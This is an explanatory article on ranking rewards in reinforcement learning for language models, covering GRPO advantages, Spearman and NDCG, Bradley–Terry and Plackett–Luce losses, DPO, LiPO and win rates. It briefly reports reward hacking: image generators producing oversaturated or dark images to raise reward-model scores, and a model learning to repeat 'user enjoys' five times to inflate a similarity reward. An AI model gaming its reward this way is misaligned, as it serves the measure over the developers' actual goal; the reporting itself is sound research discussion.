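# Ranking rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, and why coarse ones can stall training

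## Rewards, groups and rankings: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a program or a second model gives each one a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make responses with high rewards more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics, programming and general helpfulness, usually after the model has learned to imitate text.

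In the simplest case, the reward depends on one response alone, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. A ranking reward depends instead on how an output compares with other outputs. This suits writing, where two readers may disagree about whether an essay deserves 6 or 8 out of 10 but still agree that it is better than another essay. It also suits search, where the goal is to put results in the right order. But a ranking covers several items at once, so someone has to work out how much of the reward each item deserves, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

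### From a reward to a change in the model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ for any prompt $x$. This distribution is called the policy and is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes.

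Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the change in one line, written here for a whole response:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes the response $y$ more likely. The number $A$ measures how good the response was. Training makes the response more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Ranking rewards, like other rewards, affect the model through $A$.

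The simplest choice for $A$ is the raw reward, which works on average but is noisy. Suppose the policy writes two responses with rewards of 10 and 11. Both rewards push up the probability of their response, and the better response gains only because its push is 10% stronger. If the worse response happens to be sampled more often in some training step, that step favours it. Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards fixes this by giving the better response $A = 0.5$ and the worse one $A = -0.5$. The number subtracted is called the baseline, and the result is the advantage.

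It may seem that subtracting something from every reward must change what the model learns. It doesn't, on average, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are. For a baseline $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0.$$

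Taking $b$ outside the sum is valid only if the baseline does not depend on the response, though it may depend on the prompt, as *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states. Under that condition, a baseline does not change the expected update, and a good one makes the update less noisy.

### The group as a baseline

A natural baseline is the reward that the policy earns on average for the prompt in question, since the advantage then measures whether a response beat the model's usual standard. Nobody knows this average exactly. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and GRPO does without it. The policy instead writes $G$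 responses to the same prompt, called the group, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation.

Suppose a model generates $G = 4$ responses to a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If one response is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct response gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each incorrect one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. (This standard deviation divides by $G$, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). Code that divides by $G-1$ gives 1.5 and −0.5.) If two of the four responses were correct, the advantages would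 be +1 and −1. If all four were correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero.

A correct response gets a larger push when it is the only one in its group than when it is one of two. Part of the difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. Lambert describes this as a bias towards such prompts, and the variant Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. Leaving it out also has a drawback, because a prompt on which only one attempt succeeds may be the kind of hard case the model can learn most from.

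The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it depends on the response and seems to violate the condition on baselines. Zhou and colleagues show that this hardly matters for GRPO without the division. The mean of the *other* $G-1$ rewards meets the condition exactly, and switching to it multiplies every advantage by the constant $G/(G-1)$, which changes the size of the step but not its direction. In the example, this factor is 4/3, so the correct response's advantage changes from 0.75 to $1 - 0 = 1$, and each incorrect response's advantage changes from −0.25 to $0 - \tfrac13 = -\tfrac13$.

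They also prove that as $G$ grows, the error in the estimated update approaches that of an ideal algorithm that knows the policy's true average reward on each prompt. The main part of the error shrinks like $1/G$, and the extra error from estimating the average shrinks like $1/G^2$. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, which makes the extra error small.

All of this assumes that each reward depends only on its own response. As Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, the other responses' rewards are then independent of the response being scored, so subtracting their mean removes noise and leaves the expected update unchanged. This reasoning fails when rewards depend on the rest of the group.

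The basic form of GRPO described in *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a response the same advantage, so an essay's good opening gets the same advantage as its muddled ending. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model, but neither affects how rewards become advantages.

GRPO has become very common. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, though interest in critics has since revived. In their more than 1,200 training runs, PPO generally did better when each update used few responses, but GRPO often matched or beat it when each update used many. Most work on ranking rewards builds on GRPO or a close relative, and the group matters a good deal in that work.

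### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise rewards

A pointwise reward, such as the correctness check above, depends on one response alone. In *PoLi-RL*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5 under a stated condition. For example, a sentence about a basketball player shooting from beyond the three-point line and one about a player taking a free throw are similar if the condition is the player's activity, but dissimilar if it is the distance from the basket. To compute their pointwise reward, they divide the gap between the model's score and the human score by 4, the largest possible gap, and subtract the result from 1. If people gave a pair 5 and the model gives it 4, the reward is 0.75.

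A pairwise reward comes from comparing outputs two at a time. For example, a judge (a model that scores or compares responses during training) might read two essays and pick the better one. When the outputs are similarity scores, no judge is needed, because the model can earn a reward for giving the higher score to the sentence pair that people scored higher.

A listwise reward comes from the order of a whole list of responses. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that takes several responses together as input and outputs their order. They argue that a model that scores each response in isolation can't compare it with the others, so sorting the separate scores may give a poor ranking.

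These three words describe what goes into the reward, not who receives it. A listwise reward can be a shared reward, where every member of the list gets the same number, or a separate number for each member, based for example on how far that member is from its proper place. The difference has large effects on training, but readers can't tell from the word "listwise" which kind a paper uses.

### What the ranking puts in order

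The same vocabulary also covers three quite different arrangements.

In one setup, responses to the same prompt are ranked against each other. For example, the prompt asks for an essay on whether cities should ban cars, the policy writes eight essays, and a judge, not the policy, ranks them from best to worst. The ranking contains exactly the members of the group, so $G = 8$.

In another setting, the policy's answer is itself a ranking. For example, someone searches for advice on pruning apple trees, and the policy responds with a list of $N = 10$ documents, with the most useful first. GRPO still samples a group of answers, but each answer is a complete list of ten documents.

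The remaining arrangement ranks separate inputs by the scores that the model gives them. The policy reads 24 pairs of sentences, one pair at a time, and each response contains a single similarity score. The training program then sorts the 24 scores, and the reward depends on whether their order matches the order of the human scores. Here $N = 24$, which is also the list size at which Song and colleagues got their best results. The policy still scores each pair $G$ times, and those attempts form a group, but the ranking is across different pairs.

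| | Essays | Search results | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response contains | one essay | ten documents in order | one score |
| The ranking orders | $G = 8$ responses to one prompt | $N = 10$ items inside one response | $N = 24$ separate inputs |
| The order comes from | a judge or reward model | the policy's own list | sorting the policy's scores |
| The reward checks it against | nothing: the judge's order is the reward | the documents' known relevance | the human scores |

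A technique that suits one arrangement may not apply to another. Giving different tokens of a response different advantages could help with the list of documents, where different tokens name different items, but it wouldn't obviously help put 24 scores from 24 separate responses in the right order.

### Measuring an order, and why the measures have no useful slope

When a correct order exists, the reward needs some measure of how close the model came to it. Two measures are common.

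Spearman correlation compares two orderings of the same $N$ things and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of thing $i$. Suppose people score five sentence pairs 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the model scores them 4.6, 4.8, 3.1, 1.5 and 2.0. Counting from the top, the human ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model's ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the differences are 1 or −1 and one is 0, so the squares sum to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. With 24 pairs and only five possible whole-number scores, ties are unavoidable. Tied things then share the average of their ranks, and $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Papers often multiply the result by 100, so the 48.18 that Song and colleagues report as their best result means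 $\rho \approx 0.48$.

Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave the five pairs 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 would get a perfect correlation of 1, although its scores would be far too low for most of the pairs.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) comes from the evaluation of search engines, where a mistake at the top of the list matters more than one at the bottom. Each document has a relevance grade. In the form that *ScoreStop* (2026) sets out, the document at position $r$, with grade $\mathrm{rel}_r$, contributes a gain divided by a discount that grows down the list:

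$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \frac{2^{\mathrm{rel}_r} - 1}{\log_2(1+r)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG\ of\ the\ best\ possible\ order}}.$$

For example, three documents with grades 2, 1 and 0 have gains of 3, 1 and 0. The discounts for their positions are 1, 1.585 and 2. The best order has a DCG of $3 + 1/1.585 \approx 3.63$. If the model swaps the top two documents, the DCG falls to $1 + 3/1.585 \approx 2.89$ and the NDCG is 0.80. If it swaps the bottom two, the DCG is $3 + 1/2 = 3.5$ and the NDCG is 0.96. The Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

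The grades strongly affect how much the top of the list dominates the score. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) derives them from positions in a reference list, so in a list of ten the first item has grade 10 and the last has grade 1. The gains then run from 1,023 down to 1, and the score depends almost entirely on the first few places.

Most machine learning uses derivatives to work out how a small change in each weight would change the measure of success, then moves the weights in the direction that improves it. Neither Spearman correlation nor NDCG allows this. In the example with five sentence pairs, raising the model's first score from 4.6 to 4.7 leaves $\rho$ at 0.8. It stays there until the score passes 4.8, when the first two pairs change places and $\rho$ jumps to 0.9. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) explains that ranks are piecewise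 constant functions of the scores, so their derivatives are either zero or undefined. *NeuralNDCG* (2021) makes the same point about search metrics. Where the derivative is zero, there is no direction to move the weights in, even if the ranking is bad. Both papers construct smooth approximations that do have a slope. A language model that writes its score as text adds another discontinuity, because the digit 4 in a response can't change gradually into a 5.

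The policy-gradient update differentiates only $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of a response that the policy has already generated. The reward enters as a number and doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can be any measure that a program can compute. Song and colleagues give this as one reason for using reinforcement learning on a task evaluated mainly by Spearman correlation.

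## Using a ranking as a loss or as a reward

Suppose people have ranked several responses to each of 10,000 prompts. A developer can use the rankings to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then run reinforcement learning on its scores. The developer can also train the policy directly on the rankings, with a loss (a number that training reduces) that falls as the policy gives better-ranked responses more probability. A third option doesn't use stored rankings. The policy writes new responses at every training step, a judge ranks them, and that ranking becomes the reward.

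The choice between using a ranking as a loss and using it as a reward determines whether the policy learns from its own current responses or from old ones, and how much judging is needed during training.

### The probability of a ranking

Training on stored rankings needs a formula that links rankings to scores. For pairs, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, the probability that people prefer response $A$ to response $B$ is

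$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to a full ranking. It treats ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response from all $G$, set it aside, pick the best of the rest, and so on. If $y_1$ is the top response and $y_G$ the bottom one,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_G) = \prod_{k=1}^{G} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{G} e^{r_j}}.$$

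With two responses this is the Bradley–Terry formula, as *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) points out.

For example, let responses $A$, $B$ and $C$ have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so $A$ comes first with probability $7.39/11.11 \approx 0.67$. $B$ then beats $C$ with probability $2.72/3.72 \approx 0.73$. The ranking $A \succ B \succ C$ therefore has probability $0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49$, while the reverse order has probability 0.02. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the rankings people gave, usually by minimizing its negative logarithm.

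These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to all three scores changes none of them. Ranking data therefore can't show whether a prompt's three responses are all excellent or all poor. This matters less for GRPO because it subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant shared by all the responses to a prompt.

The formula also adapts to incomplete rankings. *STAIF* (2026) keeps only the first factor, for data where one response is best and the others are not ranked against each other. *Mult-DPO* (2026) handles a set of good items and a set of bad ones by summing over the possible orders within each set.

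### Turning rankings into a reward model

The reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is the classic example of one trained on rankings. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which was faster than collecting pairs one by one. A ranking of $G$ responses contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The reward model learned from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$.

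Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. Lambert adds that averaging the loss over a prompt's pairs keeps prompts with many responses from dominating. Without averaging, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

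The reward model is trained on rankings but gives a pointwise reward, so scoring eight new responses means running it eight times, with no human work. The policy can therefore train on its own new responses for as long as the developer likes. But the developer has to train and run another model, which is reliable only on responses similar to the ones people ranked. The training objective therefore usually penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning.

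### Putting the ranking in the loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model by solving that penalized objective on paper. If $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

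$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so $Z(x)$ cancels. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, this leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big), \qquad \ell_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

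Each step makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently gets wrong. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the preference probability is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising that probability to 0.73 takes a gap of 10 between the logarithms, which means shifting the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000. Changing the probability of each token in a 200-token response by about 5% is enough to do this.

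DPO does not sample responses during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO with a reward model at controlling sentiment, summarizing posts and answering in dialogue. However, DPO depends on stored data. The responses in a public dataset often come from a different model, and if the policy starts producing a new kind of bad response, the dataset may contain no pair that penalizes it. To reduce the mismatch between the model and the dataset, Rafailov and colleagues train the reference on the preferred responses before DPO begins.

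### Do longer lists help?

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) extended the loss from pairs to whole rankings in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, with a method called PRO. Its loss has the Plackett–Luce form, with the average log-probability per token as the score, plus a supervised term that teaches the policy to imitate the top response. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA on dialogues and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. With two responses per prompt, PRO scored 55.4 and DPO 52.8. Adding a third response written by ChatGPT raised the scores to 68.0 and 64.1. When the third response came from the weaker model Alpaca instead, PRO scored 58.7 and DPO 59.3. The quality of the extra response seems to have mattered more than the choice of loss.

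Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) offer a cleaner test in *LiPO* because they compared seven losses on the same lists of eight responses. A ranking model compared all the pairs in each list, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. They then trained a small policy with each loss and had the language model PaLM 2 compare its outputs with reference answers. The Plackett–Luce loss, which uses the full ranking, did no better than DPO applied to all the pairs. Both won 67.1% of comparisons for summaries, while for dialogue Plackett–Luce won 43.3% and DPO won 44.8%.

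Liu and colleagues explain this by what the order leaves out. Labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 describe a clear ranking, while 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 describe three nearly equal responses, yet the Plackett–Luce loss is the same for both. Their own method, LiPO-λ, keeps the pairs but gives each one a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|,$$

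where $\psi$ is a response's label and $\tau$ its current position when the policy's own scores sort the list. Up to a constant, the weight is the change in DCG, the unnormalised form of NDCG, if the two responses swapped places. If the top two responses are in the right order in both lists, that pair gets about 58 times as much weight in the clear ranking as in the nearly tied one.

LiPO-λ won 68.3% of comparisons on summaries, a gain within the margin of error, and 47.9% on dialogue. Human raters showed a clearer preference for it, choosing its summaries as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for the Plackett–Luce loss. It was also the only loss whose results kept improving reliably as the lists got longer. However, labeling long lists takes many comparisons, since the number grows with the square of the list's length. Liu and colleagues also tested only stored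 responses.

### A listwise loss on fresh responses

*Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a listwise loss to responses that the policy has just written. The rewards are pointwise, such as correctness checks on mathematics problems, and the method uses no ranking data. "Listwise" refers to how the loss handles the group of responses.

The method turns the $G$ rewards into target shares that add up to 1, and compares them with shares computed from the policy:

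$$w_k = \frac{e^{R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau}}, \qquad P_k = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses, and $\tau$, now a temperature, controls how sharply the target favours high rewards. The formula for $w_k$ assumes that training has not changed the policy since it generated the responses. In the main version, each response gets a push of $w_k - P_k$.

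For the earlier group of four with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, setting $\tau$ to the standard deviation, 0.433, gives target shares of 0.77 for the correct response and 0.08 for each of the others. The policy's shares all start at 0.25, so the correct response gets a push of $+0.52$ and each wrong one about $-0.17$. This 3 to 1 ratio is the same as in GRPO, but the methods differ when training makes several updates from the same responses. The push on the correct response falls to 0.27 when its share reaches 0.5, and to zero at the target. In GRPO, the correct response's advantage stays at 1.73, and only the limit on the size of a policy change holds the update back.

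With two responses, Qu and colleagues' loss has the same form as DPO's, but DPO's target preference probability is always 1, while theirs is below 1 and depends on $\tau$.

With eight responses per prompt, the main version averaged 35.3% accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 50.3%, compared with 47.6% for GRPO but only 0.4 points above Dr. GRPO. A second version of the loss, built to match GRPO's first update exactly, performed almost the same as GRPO when each set of responses was used for only one update. The benefit therefore depends on reusing responses or on choosing the main version's loss. A developer could use rewards derived from rankings, since the mathematics works for any numbers, but Qu and colleagues tested only rewards that a program can check.

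### When every candidate already has a label

*Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani, August 2026) shows a case where reinforcement learning may be the wrong tool. The task was to explain to users why a service had recommended a particular business. Language models wrote 40 candidate explanations per recommendation in advance, and a small selector picked one. Every candidate had a label measuring how similar it was to a reference explanation.

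| Selector | Similarity to the reference, 2,958 recommendations of local businesses | Same measure, 300 film recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaRank | 0.500 | 0.329 |
| Network trained to imitate LambdaRank | 0.482 | 0.289 |
| DPO | 0.475 | 0.294 |
| GRPO | 0.470 | 0.283 |
| PPO | 0.458 | 0.282 |
| Fixed rule, no learning | 0.444 | 0.263 |

LambdaRank, an older search-ranking method that weights pairs much as LiPO-λ does, performed best on both datasets. Results for the learned networks varied by at most 0.003 across five training runs. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani argue that LambdaRank learns from all 40 labels, whereas PPO and GRPO try one candidate at a time and learn from its reward.

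This is plausible, but the selectors differed in more than their training method. LambdaRank used decision trees with 30 input features, while the other learned selectors were neural networks with 4,096 inputs for the business data. The network that imitated LambdaRank helps separate the two effects, because it had the same architecture as the GRPO network but learned from scores for all the candidates. It closed a little over a third of the gap between GRPO and LambdaRank on the business data, and the rest could come from the trees. The explanation also fits DPO poorly, since the DPO selector trained on up to 80 pairs per recommendation.

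None of the selectors was a language model, and they could only choose from a fixed list of 40 finished explanations. This was partly a strength, because they couldn't learn to write repetitive text that earned a high reward. When Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani instead trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write explanations, with the similarity measure as the reward, it learned within hundreds of steps to repeat "user enjoys" five times in each output.

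### Paying for the comparisons in advance

A policy that writes new text needs a reward for responses nobody has labelled. A judge can provide one by comparing the responses in pairs, usually through win rates, but comparing every pair once takes 28 judgments for 8 responses and 2,016 for 64. A pointwise scorer needs only 8 and 64. However, human scores for single responses cost more to collect at scale than pairwise preferences.

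*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a pointwise scorer from preference pairs alone. The scorer is a language model that reads one response, writes a critique and ends with a score. For each pair, it scores the preferred and rejected responses several times each, without seeing them together. A score for the preferred response earns $+1$ if it is above the rejected response's mean score, and $-1$ otherwise. A score for the rejected response earns $+1$ if it is below the preferred response's mean score.

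Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 7, 8, 6 and 8, with a mean of 7.25, and the rejected one gets 5, 7, 6 and 8, with a mean of 6.5. The 6 in the first set and the 8 in the second earn $-1$, and all the others earn $+1$. GRPO then makes the critiques and scores that earned $+1$ more likely. In this stage the scorer is the policy being trained, and the pairwise comparison is used only to compute its reward. If people judged the preferred response much better, a score has to clear the other response's mean by an extra point to earn $+1$.

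Song, Xie and colleagues tried a more obvious reward, the Bradley–Terry probability itself, averaged over the opposing scores, and training collapsed. That reward keeps rising as the gap between the scores widens, even when the order is already right, and the scores drifted to extremes. The $\pm 1$ reward does not increase with the gap once a score is on the correct side.

The 32-billion-parameter scorer, trained on the same 21,000 pairs, averaged 77.1% on two benchmarks of agreement with known preferences. A judge that saw both responses together reached 77.7%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model reached 71.6%. Single scores often tie, as they did in 8.2% of benchmark comparisons. Averaging two scores per response reduced this to 2.3% but doubled the computation.

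The scorer saved time later, when it supplied rewards for training another model. With $G = 8$, it needed 8 evaluations per prompt, while a pairwise judge called RRM needed 32 comparisons. The scorer took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, another pairwise judge, but it shortened reinforcement learning by 61 hours because judging took 210 seconds per step instead of 560. At that rate, the time saved exceeds the extra training time after about 230 steps.

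### Which one to use

DPO or LiPO-λ makes sense when good comparisons already exist, the stored responses resemble what the policy writes, and generating new ones throughout training is impractical. LiPO-λ differs little from DPO unless the lists have more than two responses, and it benefits from labels that show how far apart the responses are. If the candidates are fixed and all labeled, a plain ranking method is a sensible baseline to try before any reinforcement learning.

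Fresh responses become more important as the policy moves away from the model that generated the stored data. For a long training run, a reward model or a scorer like IRPM lets the developer use the same human comparisons over many steps. If a program can check the answers, the developer needs neither a reward model nor a scorer, because GRPO or Listwise Policy Optimization can use the checks directly. Making new comparisons at every step is the most expensive option, but it is worth considering when separate scores tie too often or don't reflect differences that a judge can see with the responses side by side.

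## Replacing scores with win rates or ranks

When a policy writes eight stories for one prompt, each story needs a reward. A reward model can score each story separately. A developer can instead reward each story for how many of the others it beats, or for its rank among all eight. The ranking can come from a judge that compares the stories or from sorting the separate scores.

### When scores cluster

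Reward models often give similar scores to a policy's responses to the same prompt. GRPO then divides small differences from the mean by a small standard deviation. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the best response gets an advantage of $0.06/0.035 \approx 1.70$. If the scores were ten times closer together, at 0.837, 0.838, 0.839 and 0.846, its advantage would still be 1.70. Differences that small could easily be noise, but GRPO would give them the same weight in the policy update.

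Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They used GRPO to train an image generator with a pointwise reward model called HPSv2. The scores kept rising, but at around step 160 the images became badly oversaturated. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Both are cases of reward hacking, where a policy earns higher rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered, and the images deteriorated sooner when it was used. This fits the explanation, although two reward models can differ in many other ways.

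A simpler remedy is not to divide by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. Scores ten times closer together then give advantages ten times smaller. Wang and colleagues object that smaller updates still train the model to exploit the reward model's flaws. This objection is good if the reward model consistently scores dark images higher, but weaker if the small differences are random.

### Two ways to turn an order into rewards

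The win rate of response $i$ is the share of the other responses that it beats:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \succ y_j\,].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the judge prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ and 0 otherwise. A story that beats five of the other seven has a win rate of $5/7 \approx 0.71$.

The linear rank reward starts from a ranking in which the best response has rank $k_i = 1$ and the worst has rank $G$:

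$$R_i = \frac{G - k_i}{G - 1}.$$

A rank reward gives the best response 1 and the worst 0, with the rest evenly spaced in between. It equals the win rate if the judge's comparisons are consistent, because the response with rank $k$ then beats $G-k$ of the other $G-1$ responses. The two rewards differ if the judge prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. Each of these three responses then has a win rate of 0.5 against the other two, but a strict ranking has to place one of them above the others.

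Here is what the rank reward does to the four scores above:

| Score | Advantage from scores | Rank reward | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | −0.85 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.82 | −0.57 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 0.90 | +1.70 | 1 | +1.34 |

The third response has a negative advantage with scores, because the 0.90 pulls the mean above its score, but a positive one with ranks, because it beats two of the other three. Training therefore makes it less likely in the first case and more likely in the second. Neither result is obviously right. If the fourth response really is much better, the policy should probably move away from responses like the third. If the 0.90 is a quirk of the reward model, using scores penalizes the third response for an error in the fourth's score.

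Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so a group's win rates always average 0.5. Gao and colleagues point out that this average can't rise, however much the policy improves. Plotting the mean reward therefore won't show progress, so a developer has to test the policy against a fixed opponent or grade its outputs with a separate scorer.

The constant average also has an advantage. A win rate depends on the rest of the group, which generally changes what GRPO optimizes. But if win rates are the only reward and GRPO skips the division, the baseline is always 0.5 and the expected update is the same as with no baseline. If a developer instead adds win rates to an ordinary pointwise reward, Gao and colleagues' result implies that the win-rate part counts $G/(G-1)$ times as much as intended, which is 14% too much with eight responses and twice as much as intended with two. They also show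 that the update from win rates isn't in general the gradient of any objective, so a judge with circular preferences could make the policy cycle.

### Is the wider spread what helps?

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for using win rates, and the first is "amplified reward variance". Win rates spread out between 0 and 1 even when image scores cluster tightly, and they argue that this spread makes the advantages more informative.

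Win rates can't help by increasing the variance of the rewards, because they are standardised too. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of exactly 1, whether the rewards ran from 0.81 to 0.90 or from 0 to 1. Multiplying every score by ten would also increase the variance, but it leaves every advantage unchanged. With two responses, scores and win rates give identical advantages of +1 and −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) makes the same point about groups of two, where standardised GRPO depends only on which response has the higher reward. Any benefit in larger groups must come from something other than the increased variance.

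Ranks may help because they resist outliers. Suppose the reward model gives the fourth response 2.00 instead of 0.90. The other three then get advantages of −0.60, −0.58 and −0.56, so the differences between them almost disappear, but the ranks don't change. Niu and colleagues argue that reward models are prone to such extreme scores because the Bradley–Terry loss always favours a wider gap. With eight responses, a single outlier above seven equal scores gets an advantage of 2.65, whereas the top response gets at most 1.53 when advantages are computed from ranks.

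The other possibility is that comparing responses produces better judgments. A judge that scores eight responses in eight separate calls may be stricter in some calls than in others. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) measures how much rewards vary when the judge evaluates the same responses again. The average variance was 0.026 when the judge scored responses separately and 0.016 when it ranked them together, a reduction of 37.6%. This is evidence that ranking makes judgments steadier, but they aren't necessarily better, since a judge that always preferred the longest response would also be perfectly steady.

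Some judges are also worse at comparing than this argument assumes. In *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on visual generation, Qwen3.5-9B gave inconsistent verdicts on 54.7% of pairs when the two candidates swapped places, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper uses pairwise preferences to train its reward model but pointwise scores to train the generator, partly to limit the computation needed for judging.

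### Separating the ranking from the judge

Switching from scores to win rates often means switching judges as well. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues ran a control in which they scored each group of eight images with UnifiedReward, sorted the scores to get win rates, and trained on those. Their full method instead compares the images in pairs with a different model, UnifiedReward-Think. Niu and colleagues made a similar comparison for writing, training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They used two ordinary reward models, Skywork and URM, and a comparative judge, their own listwise Ranking Reward Model.

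| Source | Benchmark | Original reward model | Trained on scores | Trained on the same scores as win rates or ranks | Trained with a comparative judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UniGenBench (images) | UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 64.32 | 69.46 |
| Niu and colleagues | WritingBench | Skywork | 72.88 | 73.64 | 81.33 |
| Niu and colleagues | WritingBench | URM | 73.12 | 74.71 | 81.33 |

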